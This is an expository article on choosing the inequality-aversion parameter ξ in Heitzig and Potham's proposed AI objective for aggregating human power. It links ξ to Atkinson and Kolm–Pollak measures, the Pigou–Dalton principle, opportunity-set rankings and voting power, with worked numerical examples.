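# Choosing an inequality-aversion parameter for distributions of human power

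## What does it mean to be averse to unequal power?

Inequality aversion is the view that, of two distributions with the same total, the more equal one is better. An inequality-aversion parameter is a number that sets how much of the total one would give up for a more equal division. Economists use such parameters mainly to compare distributions of income. In AI safety research, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) applied the idea to power, meaning what a person is able to bring about. It proposes that an AI system choose its actions by their effect on human power, which requires a formula that combines many people's power into a single score. One parameter in the formula, ξ (xi), sets how much more the power of weak people counts in that score than the power of strong people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving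 AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) later derived the same kind of formula from axioms.

Such a score is needed whenever an action widens one person's choices and narrows another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organize its own work. They also simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where an assistant learned to help one simulated person (the user) while another (the bystander) pursued their own goals. In each grid, they measured how much a person's actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later, and compared the bystander's influence with its level when the assistant acted at random.

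The bystander ended up with less influence in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander in place. The figure was 27 percent when its objective was to increase the user's influence, and 96 percent when its objective was to infer the user's goal and serve it. We can infer little from toy grids about how often real assistants do this, but the results show that a bystander can lose influence without anyone intending it, and that the objective makes a large difference.

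As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's influence, with equal weights. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost out, this raised the bystander's influence in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers call the choice of weights "non-trivial" and see no ground truth about whom to prioritize. They assign weights by role, user or bystander, whereas the weighting that ξ produces depends only on how much power a person has. An equal-weight sum stays the same when influence passes from the weaker person to the stronger one.

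### Counting what a person can attain

Comparing people's power requires a unit, and Heitzig and Potham base theirs on goals. In their framework, a goal is the set of states of the world in which what the person wants has come about. The AI system goes through a list of goals the person might have instead of trying to find out which one they actually have, on the grounds that human goals change and can't be determined from behavior.

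For each possible goal, the system computes a goal-attainment capability C, between 0 and 1. If the goal is already attained, C is 1. If not, C is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore a discounted probability of attaining the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 0.90 for a goal the person is sure to reach in ten steps. For a goal with a 50% chance of being attained at the next step and no chance afterwards, C is 0.495.

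The probabilities come from the AI system's model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including their mistakes and habits, and of how everyone else would act, including the system itself. Individual power in this sense is how wide a range of goals a person could attain, given how everyone else will act. It can therefore change without any change in the person. For example, someone with the key to a room has less power if the AI system is about to block the corridor leading to it.

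Two steps turn the capabilities into one number:

- option count: X = Σ C^ζ, summed over all the person's possible goals
- bits of power: I = log₂ X

The option count X is the effective number of goals the person can attain. If a person is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose, then (leaving the discount aside) every C is 1, X is k, and the person has log₂ k bits of power. Each doubling of the options adds one bit, so two options are 1 bit and eight are 3 bits. A person with only one possible outcome has no choice, so their option count is 1 and they have 0 bits of power.

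The exponent ζ (zeta) discounts goals that a person can attain only by luck. Heitzig and Potham explain it by comparing two people. One can choose between two certain outcomes, which gives an option count of X = 2 × 1^ζ = 2. The other can choose only which of two coins to toss, and each coin has its own pair of outcomes. This person can reach four goals, each with probability one half, so X = 4 × (1/2)^ζ. If ζ were 1, X would be 2 for both people, and they would count as equally powerful. With any ζ above 1, the coin-tosser has less power. At ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favor, the coin-tosser's option count is 1, the same as for somebody with no choice.

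Their main argument for ζ = 2 is one of symmetry. If a person picks freely among k outcomes, the person has log₂ k bits. If chance picks among them with equal probability, whatever the person does, the person has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, and only ζ = 2 makes that the exact negative of the first figure. This is a reason of formal elegance more than of ethics, and Heitzig and Potham claim no more for it than that the choice is a natural one. (Negative power arises only in stripped-down cases like this. Elsewhere their 2026 version requires every state of the world to fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power at 0 bits or above.)

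A longer menu can mean less power because the model of behavior includes mistakes. Suppose a person facing k options finds the one they want with probability 10/(9 + k), which is one instance of the error model that Heitzig and Potham use. At ζ = 2, the option count is 1.65 for two options, reaches its maximum of 2.78 at nine, and falls to 0.84 at a hundred, so by this measure a person with a hundred options has less power than a person with two.

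The measure counts goals whether or not anyone cares about them, so a person who loses the one thing they care about and gains three things they would never want comes out as more powerful. The count also depends on how finely one divides the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this in an appendix, noting that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They consider making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list.

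### From a list of powers to a ranking

The definition produces a list with one number per person. If an action raises some of the numbers and lowers none, the list is enough to call the action an improvement. In most hard cases, an action raises some numbers and lowers others. In the meeting-room example, with invented figures, the manager and a colleague have four options each if the assistant leaves the calendar alone. If it books the rooms ahead, the manager has 32 options and the colleague has two.

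| Action | Manager | Colleague | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the calendar alone | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Book the rooms ahead | 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 bits | 1 bit |

Booking is better if we judge by the sum, and leaving the calendar alone is better if we judge by the minimum. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which option is better, since both columns come from the same four numbers. They disagree about aggregate power, the single score that combines everyone's individual power at one moment. An assistant that has to act will in effect follow some ranking, whether or not its designers thought about it. A designer who leaves the colleague out of the objective has also chosen a rather harsh ranking, which gives the colleague's power no weight.

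The parameter ξ sets where a ranking falls between the sum and the minimum. The aggregate in Heitzig and Potham adds up 2^(−ξI) over all people and ranks outcomes higher the smaller that total is. It ranks outcomes like the sum of bits when ξ is close to 0 and like the minimum when ξ is very large. In the meeting-room case, the assistant's better action is to book the rooms if ξ is below about 0.88 and to leave them free if ξ is above that. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in their 2025 version, and at that value the colleague's drop from 2 bits to 1 outweighs any gain for the manager, however large. The 2026 version requires only that ξ be greater than 0.

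The inequality-aversion parameter concerns differences in power between people at one moment. Separate parameters govern how the system weighs power now against power later and a safe prospect against a risky one.

### The Pigou–Dalton principle

Whether a score is averse to inequality at all is a simpler question than how averse it is. Economists test for this aversion with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person improves the distribution, as long as it does not reverse their order. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, called it the principle of transfers and cited an earlier book by Arthur Pigou, so it now bears both names.

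Suppose one person earns 50,000 a year and another earns 20,000. If the richer person gives the poorer one 5,000, they have 45,000 and 25,000, and the distribution is better. A transfer of 15,000, half the difference, improves it most, since both then have 35,000. A transfer of 30,000 doesn't improve it at all, because the two have just swapped incomes. The total is 70,000 in every case.

Dalton used the principle to rule out bad measures of inequality. The average distance of incomes from the mean, for instance, fails it. If the state taxes people just below the mean to pay pensions to the poor, this average does not change, although money has gone from better-off people to worse-off ones.

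Dalton objected to inequality because an extra pound adds less to a person's welfare the richer the person is, so an unequal division produces less welfare than an equal division of the same total. Heitzig and Potham instead adopt the principle because they do not want the AI system to concentrate power in a few hands. They apply it to power measured in bits, so moving one bit from somebody with 5 bits to somebody with 1, leaving them with 4 and 2, must raise aggregate power.

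The plain sum of bits fails this requirement because it is 6 both before and after the transfer. The minimum passes here, but it does not change when the transfer is between two people who both stay above the weakest person. Every ξ greater than 0 passes in all cases. Being averse to unequal power, in the minimal sense, therefore means ranking an outcome higher after an equalizing transfer, even though the total is the same.

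That leaves the strength of the aversion open. Dalton pointed out that the principle can decide a comparison only if the total and the number of people stay the same. It therefore doesn't apply to booking the meeting rooms, which raises the total from 4 bits to 6, or to most things an AI system might do, which create or destroy options instead of transferring them intact. For incomes, Dalton also suggested taking a person's welfare to be a constant minus 1/x, where x is the income. Replacing income with the option count gives the same ranking as ξ = 1. He offered this formula as a compromise between plausibility and simplicity, and conceded that nobody knew precisely how welfare depends on income.

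There is even less evidence about ξ in practice. Heitzig and Potham's work is a design proposal. Its only experiment, in the 2025 version, put one robot and one human in a gridworld, where the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside. With only one human, the experiment could not test trade-offs between people. The 2026 version is theoretical and leaves scalable algorithms, trials with human subjects and independent attempts to break the approach to later work. No deployed AI system is publicly known to use the score, though a developer could use something like it without announcing it.

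Anyone building such a system would have to choose a value for ξ and justify it. The justification could come from further axioms, a guaranteed minimum of control for everyone, moral argument, or the choices people make when they face the trade-off in surveys or public policy. The builder would also want to know how much the system's behavior depends on ξ, since the choice between 0.9 and 3 matters only if the system would act differently at those values.

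## Which formulas run from the sum to the minimum?

The sum and the minimum are the two ends of a family of averages that mathematicians call generalized means. Each member of the family has an exponent p. To compute it, raise everyone's value to the power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then take the p-th root, which undoes the first step and brings the answer back to the original unit:

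- generalized mean: M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The result always lies between the smallest and the largest value, and it falls as p falls unless all the values are equal. Three people with option counts of 1, 4 and 16 illustrate this.

At p = 1, the power and the root change nothing, and the formula gives the arithmetic mean, 21/3 = 7. For a fixed number of people, ranking by the arithmetic mean is the same as ranking by the sum.

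At p = −1, the first step replaces each option count with its reciprocal, which gives 1, 1/4 and 1/16. These average 0.4375, and the reciprocal of that average is the harmonic mean, about 2.29. The weakest person's reciprocal is the largest of the three, so it dominates the average. If the strongest person's options double from 16 to 32, the harmonic mean rises only from 2.29 to 2.34. If the weakest person's options double from 1 to 2, it rises to 3.69.

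The case p = 0 needs a detour, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1 and there is no such thing as a zeroth root. For p close to 0, however, x^p is approximately 1 + p ln x. The average of the powers is then about 1 + pL, where L is the average of the logarithms, and the p-th root of 1 + pL approaches e^L as p shrinks. That is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all n values. For the three people it is the cube root of 64, which is 4. (At p = 0.01 the formula gives 4.03.)

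As p goes towards minus infinity, the generalized mean approaches the smallest value, m. If we divide every value by m, the ratio is 1 for the weakest person and more than 1 for everybody stronger. Raising these ratios to a large negative power brings those above 1 close to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged, so the average of the powers stays between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of people. The generalized mean therefore lies between m and m × n^(1/|p|), and n^(1/|p|) shrinks to 1. With three people, the result is at most about 1.12 times the smallest value at p = −10, and about 1.01 times at p = −100.

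Because power is measured in bits, "the sum" can mean the sum of options or the sum of bits. Ranking by the sum of options is p = 1 on option counts. Ranking by the sum of bits is p = 0, because the base-2 logarithm of the geometric mean is the average number of bits. The three people have 0, 2 and 4 bits, an average of 2, so their geometric mean is 4 options. The two rankings can disagree. Three people with five options each have fewer options in total than our unequal three (15 against 21), but more bits (about 7 against 6).

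### Atkinson's form

The British economist Anthony Atkinson brought this family into the study of income inequality in 1970. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality. They add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

Atkinson imagined an impartial judge who scores income distributions. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, sets out the scoring rule, which has a single parameter ε (epsilon) for the judge's aversion to inequality:

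- score: the average of x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or the average of ln x if ε = 1

When ε is above 1, x^(1−ε) falls as income rises. Dividing by 1−ε, which is then negative, reverses the direction so that higher income still counts as an improvement.

The score has no natural unit, so Atkinson converted it into an income, the equally distributed equivalent. If everyone had this income, the judge would consider the result exactly as good as the actual distribution. We find it by equating the score of n equal incomes with the score of the actual ones. The divisor cancels, and taking the root leaves a generalized mean with exponent p = 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the equivalent is the arithmetic mean, and the judge doesn't mind inequality. At ε = 1 it is the geometric mean, and at ε = 2 the harmonic mean.

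For the option counts 1, 4 and 16, the equivalent at ε = 2 is 2.29 options, compared with an average of 7. A judge with that parameter would give up about 67 percent of the options if the rest were shared equally. This fraction is Atkinson's index of inequality, and at ε = 1 it is 43 percent.

The equivalent also makes the meeting-room case easier to read. Leaving the calendar alone gives four options each, so the equivalent is 4 at every ε. Booking the rooms ahead splits the options 32 to 2, and the equivalent falls from 17 at ε = 0 to 8 at ε = 1 and 3.76 at ε = 2, approaching 2 as ε goes to infinity. Booking is the better action only while its equivalent is above 4, which holds for ε below about 1.88.

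Other formulas weight people by their rank instead of the size of their income. Creedy notes that one of these is the score behind the Gini index, the most common measure of inequality in official statistics.

### Ratios or differences

In Atkinson's form, only the ratios between incomes matter. If everyone's income doubles, so does the equivalent, and no comparison between distributions changes. Economists call this constant relative inequality aversion. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) compares Atkinson's form with the Kolm–Pollak form, which also transforms each income, averages the results and converts the average back, but transforms each income y into −e^(−αy). The parameter α (alpha) sets the aversion to inequality.

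- Kolm–Pollak equivalent: −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αy))

Here only the differences matter. If everyone gains the same amount, the equivalent rises by that amount and no comparison changes, which is constant absolute inequality aversion. Two people with incomes of 20,000 and 50,000 show the contrast:

| Incomes | Atkinson, ε = 2 | Kolm–Pollak, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 and 50,000 | 28,571 | 26,446 |
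| Both doubled | 57,143 | 46,907 |
| Both raised by 10,000 | 40,000 | 36,446 |

Doubling both incomes doubles the Atkinson equivalent but less than doubles the Kolm–Pollak equivalent, because the gap between the incomes grows from 30,000 to 60,000. Adding 10,000 to both incomes raises the Kolm–Pollak equivalent by 10,000 and the Atkinson equivalent by more, because the richer person then has only twice as much as the poorer, down from two and a half times as much.

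Unlike ε, α has a unit, so someone who switches from dollars to cents has to divide α by 100 to keep the same ranking.

The Kolm–Pollak equivalent also runs from the average income to the lowest as α increases. For small α, e^(−αy) is about 1 − αy, so the average of these terms depends only on the average income. For large α, the poorest person's term is much larger than the others. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the equivalent to the distances residents travel to a facility. Distance is a burden, so the signs reverse, and the equivalent runs from the average distance to the longest.

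### The formula for aggregate power

Heitzig and Potham apply the Kolm–Pollak form to bits of power. If a person has I bits, their aggregate is:

- aggregate power: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

The terms inside the sum differ only in using base 2 instead of e, so α equals 0.69ξ. For people with 0, 2 and 4 bits and ξ = 1, the terms are 1, 1/4 and 1/16. These are the same reciprocals that went into the harmonic mean of the option counts 1, 4 and 16, because a person with b bits has 2^b options.

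I, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the option count X, so 2^I = X and 2^(−ξI) = (2^I)^(−ξ) = X^(−ξ). The sum in P is therefore the sum of X^(−ξ), which also appears in the generalized mean of option counts with p = −ξ. Atkinson's parameter is ε = 1 − p, so ε = 1 + ξ. At ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate ranks distributions by the harmonic mean of option counts, which is Atkinson's form with ε = 2.

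Giving everyone c more bits multiplies everyone's option count by 2^c, so a ranking that stays the same when everyone gains equally many bits also stays the same when everyone's options grow by the same factor. Constant absolute aversion on bits is therefore the same property as constant relative aversion on option counts. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called the form a natural choice because of this equivalence. Fleurbaey and Zambrano make the same substitution in the proof of one of their theorems, where taking logarithms turns an Atkinson parameter of 1 + α into a Kolm–Pollak parameter of α. Whether to aim for equality of bits or of options depends on the scale used to measure a transfer, which the algebra can't determine.

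The relation between P and the generalized mean M of the option counts is P = ξ log₂ M − log₂ n. With ξ and the number of people n fixed, P rises exactly when M does, so the two always produce the same ranking, but their values differ considerably. For the three people at ξ = 1, P is −0.39 even though nobody has less than 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of a negative P as the negative of an aggregate disempowerment. Because of the factor ξ, values of P computed with different ξ are not comparable. For example, a single person with 3 bits has P = 3 at ξ = 1 and P = 6 at ξ = 2.

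The term log₂ n comes from summing over people instead of averaging. Each additional person lowers P by adding a positive term to the sum, even if that person has more power than everyone else, whereas a generalized mean would then rise. This difference doesn't matter if every available action leaves the same people in the population.

The two ends work as they do for incomes. When ξ is small, 2^(−ξI) is about 1 − 0.69ξI, so the sum of these terms is smallest where the total number of bits is largest. At ξ = 0, every term is 1 and all distributions get the same score, so the formula matches the ranking by total bits only in the limit as ξ approaches 0. At ξ = 10, the person with 0 bits contributes 1 and the person with 2 bits contributes about a millionth, so the ranking is close to that of the minimum.

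### Why not average the bits directly

Taking a generalized mean of the bits themselves, without the exponentials, causes a problem when someone has no choice and therefore 0 bits. For any exponent at or below 0, the whole distribution then scores 0, however much power the others have. (With p = −1, the formula requires 1/0, so this score is the limiting value.) Bits of 0, 2 and 4 would tie with 0, 0 and 0, and an AI system with this objective would be indifferent to what happens to everyone else as long as one person had no choice.

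Negative bits, which the 2025 version allows, cause worse problems. The harmonic mean of −2 bits and 1 bit is 2/(−1/2 + 1) = 4, while the harmonic mean of 1 bit and 1 bit is only 1, although the second pair is better off. With p = −2, squaring removes the sign, so −2 bits count the same as 2. Raising a negative number to a power such as 1/2 or −1/2 gives no real value.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a formula of this type for incomes. It amounts to a generalized mean of the logarithm of income relative to a baseline c, and they define it only for incomes of at least c. If we apply their formula to option counts, with a baseline of one option, it becomes the generalized mean of bits. A person with no choice has one option and is therefore exactly at the baseline.

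A lower baseline avoids the zero, but the answer then depends on the baseline, so the designer would have a second number to justify. A baseline of half an option adds one bit to everyone's figure, so 0, 2 and 4 bits become 1, 3 and 5. Their harmonic mean is 1.96, or 0.96 after subtracting the added bit. A baseline of a sixteenth of an option gives 1.54 bits by the same calculation.

The exponential form avoids all of this because 2^(−ξI) is positive for any I, and adding a constant to everyone's bits raises the equivalent by that same constant. At ξ = 1, the equivalent for the three people is 1.19 bits once the constant is subtracted again, whatever its value.

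### What one person's gain is worth in terms of another's

Most concretely, ξ is a rate of exchange. If one person has one bit less power than another, meaning half as many options, ξ determines how much more a small gain for the weaker person improves the score than the same gain for the stronger person.

A person with I bits contributes −2^(−ξI) to the quantity that the AI system tries to raise. The slope of this contribution, 0.69ξ × 2^(−ξI), is the person's weight per bit. This weight is 2^ξ times as large for someone with one bit fewer, so a small fraction of a bit counts twice as much for the weaker person at ξ = 1 and eight times as much at ξ = 3.

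The ratio is twice as large per option as per bit, because one extra option adds twice as many bits for someone who starts with half as many options. The weaker person's weight per option is therefore 2^(1+ξ) times the stronger person's, or 4 times at ξ = 1. Both ratios compound with each additional bit of difference. If the assistant books the rooms ahead, the colleague is four bits below the manager, and at ξ = 1 the colleague's weight is 16 times the manager's per bit and 256 times per option.

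Economists explain ε the same way. Fleurbaey and Zambrano write that a coefficient of 3 makes it worth taking eight dollars from someone to give one dollar to a person half as rich, since 2³ = 8. They warn that these rates hold only for infinitesimal amounts. As a transfer grows, each further dollar gained counts for less and each further dollar lost counts for more, so large transfers need the full formula.

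In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham state that at ξ = 1, for large enough k, taking one of a person's k options can be compensated by giving at least two new options to someone else with k options, or at least five to someone with 2k. The rates above would suggest one and four.

At ξ = 1, the preferred distribution is the one with the smaller sum of 1/X. If two people have k options each, the sum is 1/k + 1/k. If one of them loses an option and the other gains m, it becomes 1/(k−1) + 1/(k+m). The new sum is smaller only if m is greater than k/(k−2), or 1 + 2/(k−2). This is always more than 1, so one new option is never enough, but two are enough once k is above 4. If the person who gains starts with 2k options, m has to exceed 4k/(k−3), or 4 + 12/(k−3), so four new options are never enough, but five are enough once k is above 15.

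So the example is correct, and "large enough" turns out to mean at least 5 options in one case and at least 16 in the other. With smaller menus the price goes up steeply:

| Options before the loss (k) | New options needed by someone with k | New options needed by someone with 2k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| 3 | 4 | no number suffices |
| 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
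| 16 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |

The same value of ξ can therefore look mild in one case and severe in another. With ξ = 1, the exchange rate is two or five to one for people with a hundred options, but if a person goes from three options to two, no gain to somebody with six options can make up for the loss.

### Converting between the parameters

The table lists the parameters side by side, with p and ε applying to option counts and ξ to bits. The last two columns give a person's weight as a multiple of the weight of someone with one more bit.

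Heitzig and Potham's condition that ξ be greater than 0 excludes the first two rows. In the first row, the score would rise when a bit passes from a weaker person to a stronger one. Converting a parameter only changes the notation, so subtracting 1 from a value of ε estimated for income does not make it a judgment about power.

| p | ε | ξ | Mean of option counts | Result for 1, 4 and 16 | Weight per bit | Weight per option |
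|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | arithmetic | 7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 (as a limit) | geometric | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no common name | 2.94 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | harmonic | 2.29 | 2 | 4 |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | no common name | 1.68 | 4 | 8 |
| −3 | 4 | 3 | no common name | 1.43 | 8 | 16 |
| −∞ | ∞ | ∞ | minimum | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

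## What counts as an equalizing transfer of power?

We don't need to define a transfer to apply the Pigou–Dalton principle to incomes, because one person gains the same amount of money that the other loses. To apply it to power, we have to choose the unit in which the stronger person's loss equals the weaker person's gain, and the principle has different consequences depending on whether we measure power in options or in bits.

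Suppose one person has 16 options (4 bits) and another has 2 (1 bit). If one bit passes from the stronger person to the weaker, they have 8 options (3 bits) and 4 options (2 bits). The total is still 5 bits, but the total number of options falls from 18 to 12. If one option passes instead, they have 15 and 3, which keeps the total at 18 options but raises the total bits from 5 to about 5.49. The table gives the generalized mean of the option counts in each case.

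| Exponent p | Before: 16 and 2 | One bit moved: 8 and 4 | One option moved: 15 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ranks like the sum of options) | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.33 | 5.83 | 7.85 |
| 0 (ranks like the sum of bits) | 5.66 | 5.66 | 6.71 |
| −1 (ξ = 1) | 3.56 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Moving a bit makes the distribution worse when measured by the sum of options, makes no difference when measured by the sum of bits, and improves it at ξ = 1. Moving an option improves the distribution in every row of the table except the first.

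The boundaries follow from people's weights in the score, because an equalizing transfer raises the score whenever the person with more has the smaller weight per unit. The weight per option is proportional to X^(p−1), which falls as X rises if p is below 1. The weight per bit is proportional to X^p, which falls as X rises only if p is below 0. Exponents in the range 0 ≤ p < 1 therefore satisfy the principle for options and violate it for bits. Moving a bit to the weaker person leaves the score unchanged at p = 0 and lowers it when p is between 0 and 1.

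Economists who work with Atkinson's form usually require only that ε be above 0. Heitzig and Potham state the transfer principle in bits, which requires ε above 1. Anyone who accepts the principle in bits, and also thinks that more power for one person is an improvement if nobody loses any, must also accept it for options. In the example, moving one option takes 0.09 bits from the stronger person and gives the weaker person 0.58, which amounts to a transfer of 0.09 bits plus a further gain of 0.49 bits for the weaker person.

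The reverse doesn't hold. Moving one bit halves the stronger person's options and doubles the weaker person's, so in the example the stronger person loses eight options and the weaker person gains only two. With a bigger gap, the loss is much larger. If one bit passes from somebody with 20 bits to somebody with none, the first person loses 524,288 options and the second gains one. Measured in options, this transfer is extremely leaky, meaning that most of what one person loses never reaches the other, yet it counts as an improvement at any ξ above 0.

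### Can power change hands?

There is no fixed total of power to share out. An option taken from one person need not go to anyone else, and someone who learns to read a map takes no options from others. But sometimes one person gains exactly what another loses, which can be either one bit of power or one option.

Suppose the renovation of a building involves five independent yes-or-no decisions. One person makes four of them, which gives 2⁴ = 16 options, and another person makes the fifth, which gives 2. If the first person hands one decision to the second, the first has 8 options and the second has 4. The sum of their options falls from 18 to 12, even though no decision has been lost and the two people together can still bring about 32 different results (16 × 2 before, 8 × 4 after).

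Now suppose there are 18 rooms with one key each, and each person may use one room at a time. One person has 16 keys and the other has 2. If the first gives the second a key, they have 15 and 3, so here the total number of options stays the same.

A transfer of money amounts to a transfer of bits of power if bits grow in proportion to money, and to a transfer of options if options do. Heitzig and Potham consider how their AI system would divide a resource between two people when an amount m gives each of them f(m) bits of power. They find it plausible that bits grow in proportion to money, because a person can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. If each additional item on a menu has a fixed price instead, the number of options grows in proportion to money. The system would divide the money equally in both cases.

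An unequal division of money can rank higher than an equal one if f curves upwards strongly enough, which can happen when small amounts buy nothing. Suppose a boat costs ten coins and each of two people has five. Both can only stay ashore, so each has 0 bits of power. If one of them has all ten coins, that person can stay or sail and has 1 bit, while the other still has 0. This division ranks higher for every ξ above 0, since one person has more power and nobody has less. An equalizing transfer of money can thus destroy power without giving any to the person who receives the money.

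The Pigou–Dalton principle can still be applied to power. It constrains how a score ranks distributions, and a score has to rank a distribution of 8 and 4 options against one of 16 and 2 even if nobody could turn one into the other by handing over power. But the principle has less intuitive support for power than for income. It is attractive for income partly because the poorer person gains exactly what the richer one gives up. With power, whether that is true depends on the unit, so we can't choose the unit by appealing to the idea that nothing is lost.

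### Comparing menus instead of numbers

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure inequality of opportunity. They call the set of things a person can choose an opportunity set, and they first had to say when one set offers more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the only ranking compatible with three plausible axioms is the one that counts the options:

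- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

A case with two options in each set shows how the axioms lead to ranking sets by the number of options they contain. Because a alone is as good as c alone, adding b to both makes {a, b} as good as {b, c}. Because b alone is as good as d alone, adding c to both makes {b, c} as good as {c, d}. So {a, b} is as good as {c, d}, whatever the four options are. Repeating the argument extends this to larger sets of equal size. When two sets differ in size, the larger one ranks higher by the second axiom.

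Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the principle naive. Only the third axiom looks doubtful. A set with only a train and a set with only a blue car offer no choice, so they rank equally. If we add a red car to both, the axiom requires that a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. Most people would disagree, because the two cars are nearly the same option.

*Equitable Opportunities* (Kranich 1996) moves from ranking one person's set of options to ranking distributions of sets. For two people, its axioms lead to a simple rule that a distribution is more equal when the difference between their option counts is smaller. In the example with 16 and 2 options, the difference is 14. Moving one option from the first person to the second reduces it to 12, and moving one bit instead reduces it to 4. The difference would be 0 if both people had only one option, so the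 rule measures only equality. An AI system's objective also has to value the amount of power. For continuous sets, where counting no longer works, *Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments* (Kranich 1995) gives conditions under which a numerical measure of advantage can represent such rankings.

Neither rule needs a notion of transfer. Ok and Kranich (1995) defined one for two people in *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, a working paper published in a journal in 1998. The poorer person receives an option that only the richer person has, and the richer person keeps it. If both are equally rich but have different options, each receives one of the other's. A transfer must not make the poorer person the richer one.

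Suppose the first person has only a and the second has b and c. The first step also gives the first person b, so they have {a, b} and {b, c}. They now have equally many options, so in the second step each receives what the other has, and both end up with {a, b, c}. In the larger example, the first step changes 16 and 2 to 16 and 3. The total rises from 18 to 19, but the collection of different options in the society stays fixed. This kind of transfer fits knowledge, access and legal rights much better than keys or money, since sharing a right of way doesn't take it from the people who already have it.

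For sets ranked by counting, Ok and Kranich proved a counterpart of the central theorem on income inequality, which says that three ways of calling one distribution more equal than another coincide. In their version, one distribution is at least as equal as another in all three senses or in none:

- A series of equalizing steps leads to it from the other distribution, or the two are identical.
- Every inequality-averse welfare function scores it at least as high.
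- It Lorenz-dominates the other. Apart from identical distributions, this means that the society's options are the same and either the smaller set has grown while the larger one hasn't changed, or the two sets have reached equal size without losing anything.

Mathematically, this closely matches the theory of income, but it can't help anyone choose ξ. Copying an option raises one person's power and lowers nobody's, so every score that increases with each person's power goes up, including the plain sum of options. The theorem doesn't cover the hard cases, where the stronger person loses something. Ok and Kranich compare a distribution in which one person has {a} and the other has {a, b, c} with one in which they have {a, b} and {b, c}. Judged only by the number of options, moving from the first to the second looks like an ordinary Pigou–Dalton transfer, from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2. Their ordering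 doesn't rank the two distributions, because the stronger person no longer has a.

Distributions with different totals are also hard to compare. Economists can compare incomes of 1 and 10 with incomes of 1 and 15 by looking at each person's share of the total. By this measure, the first pair is more equal. Ok and Kranich see no way to rescale sets of options like this, so they add a separate axiom that inequality rises when the richer person's set grows.

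The definition fails when options are not interchangeable. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and b to c, and we rank sets by size but break ties by the best option in each. The first person again has {a} and the second has {b, c}, so the second is richer. Giving the first person either b or c makes the sets equal in size, and the first person then ranks as richer because they have a. Since either addition reverses the order, no equalizing transfer exists. Even the perfectly equal distribution, where both have all three options, cannot be reached through equalizing transfers. Ok and Kranich call this a "very troubling observation".

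Ok (1997) concluded in *On opportunity inequality measurement* that extending Dalton's principle to opportunity sets is essentially impossible unless the sets are ranked only by how many options they contain. Heitzig and Potham's measure is a refined form of counting, in which a goal that a person may fail to attain counts as a fraction. The measure reduces each person's situation to a number before comparing people, so a transfer can always be defined as a change in two people's numbers. However, such a transfer need not correspond to any particular option that one person could hand to another.

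Counting options is easier to defend when nobody knows what people want. In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster (2010) ranks sets of options using a collection of preferences, and shows that the ranking depends on which preferences are included. At one extreme, only the best option matters, so options a person wouldn't choose add no value. At the other, every option counts equally, as in Pattanaik and Xu. An AI system that doesn't try to infer people's goals should use a measure close to counting.

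Heitzig and Potham also mention a middle way, where the system would learn which goals are likely and weight them accordingly. The same option could then add a great deal to one person's power and almost nothing to another's. Moving a bicycle from a keen cyclist to somebody who can't ride would count as a loss for the cyclist and hardly any gain for the other person, even though the bicycle arrives intact.

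### Votes

In voting, power has a natural unit, the probability that a person's vote decides the outcome. The standard calculation, named after John Banzhaf, assumes that each of the other voters independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

Suppose the three members of a committee have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs at least 51 to pass. Each member independently votes yes or no with equal probability. The first member's vote is decisive unless both others vote no, so its probability of being decisive is 3/4. The second member's vote is decisive only if the first votes yes and the third votes no, so its probability is 1/4. The third member's probability is also 1/4.

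If the first member gives one vote to the third, the three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes. Any two of them can pass a motion, so each is decisive with probability 1/2. Transferring one vote in a hundred makes them equally powerful and raises the sum of their probabilities of being decisive from 1.25 to 1.5. It also doubles the power of the second member, who took no part in the transfer.

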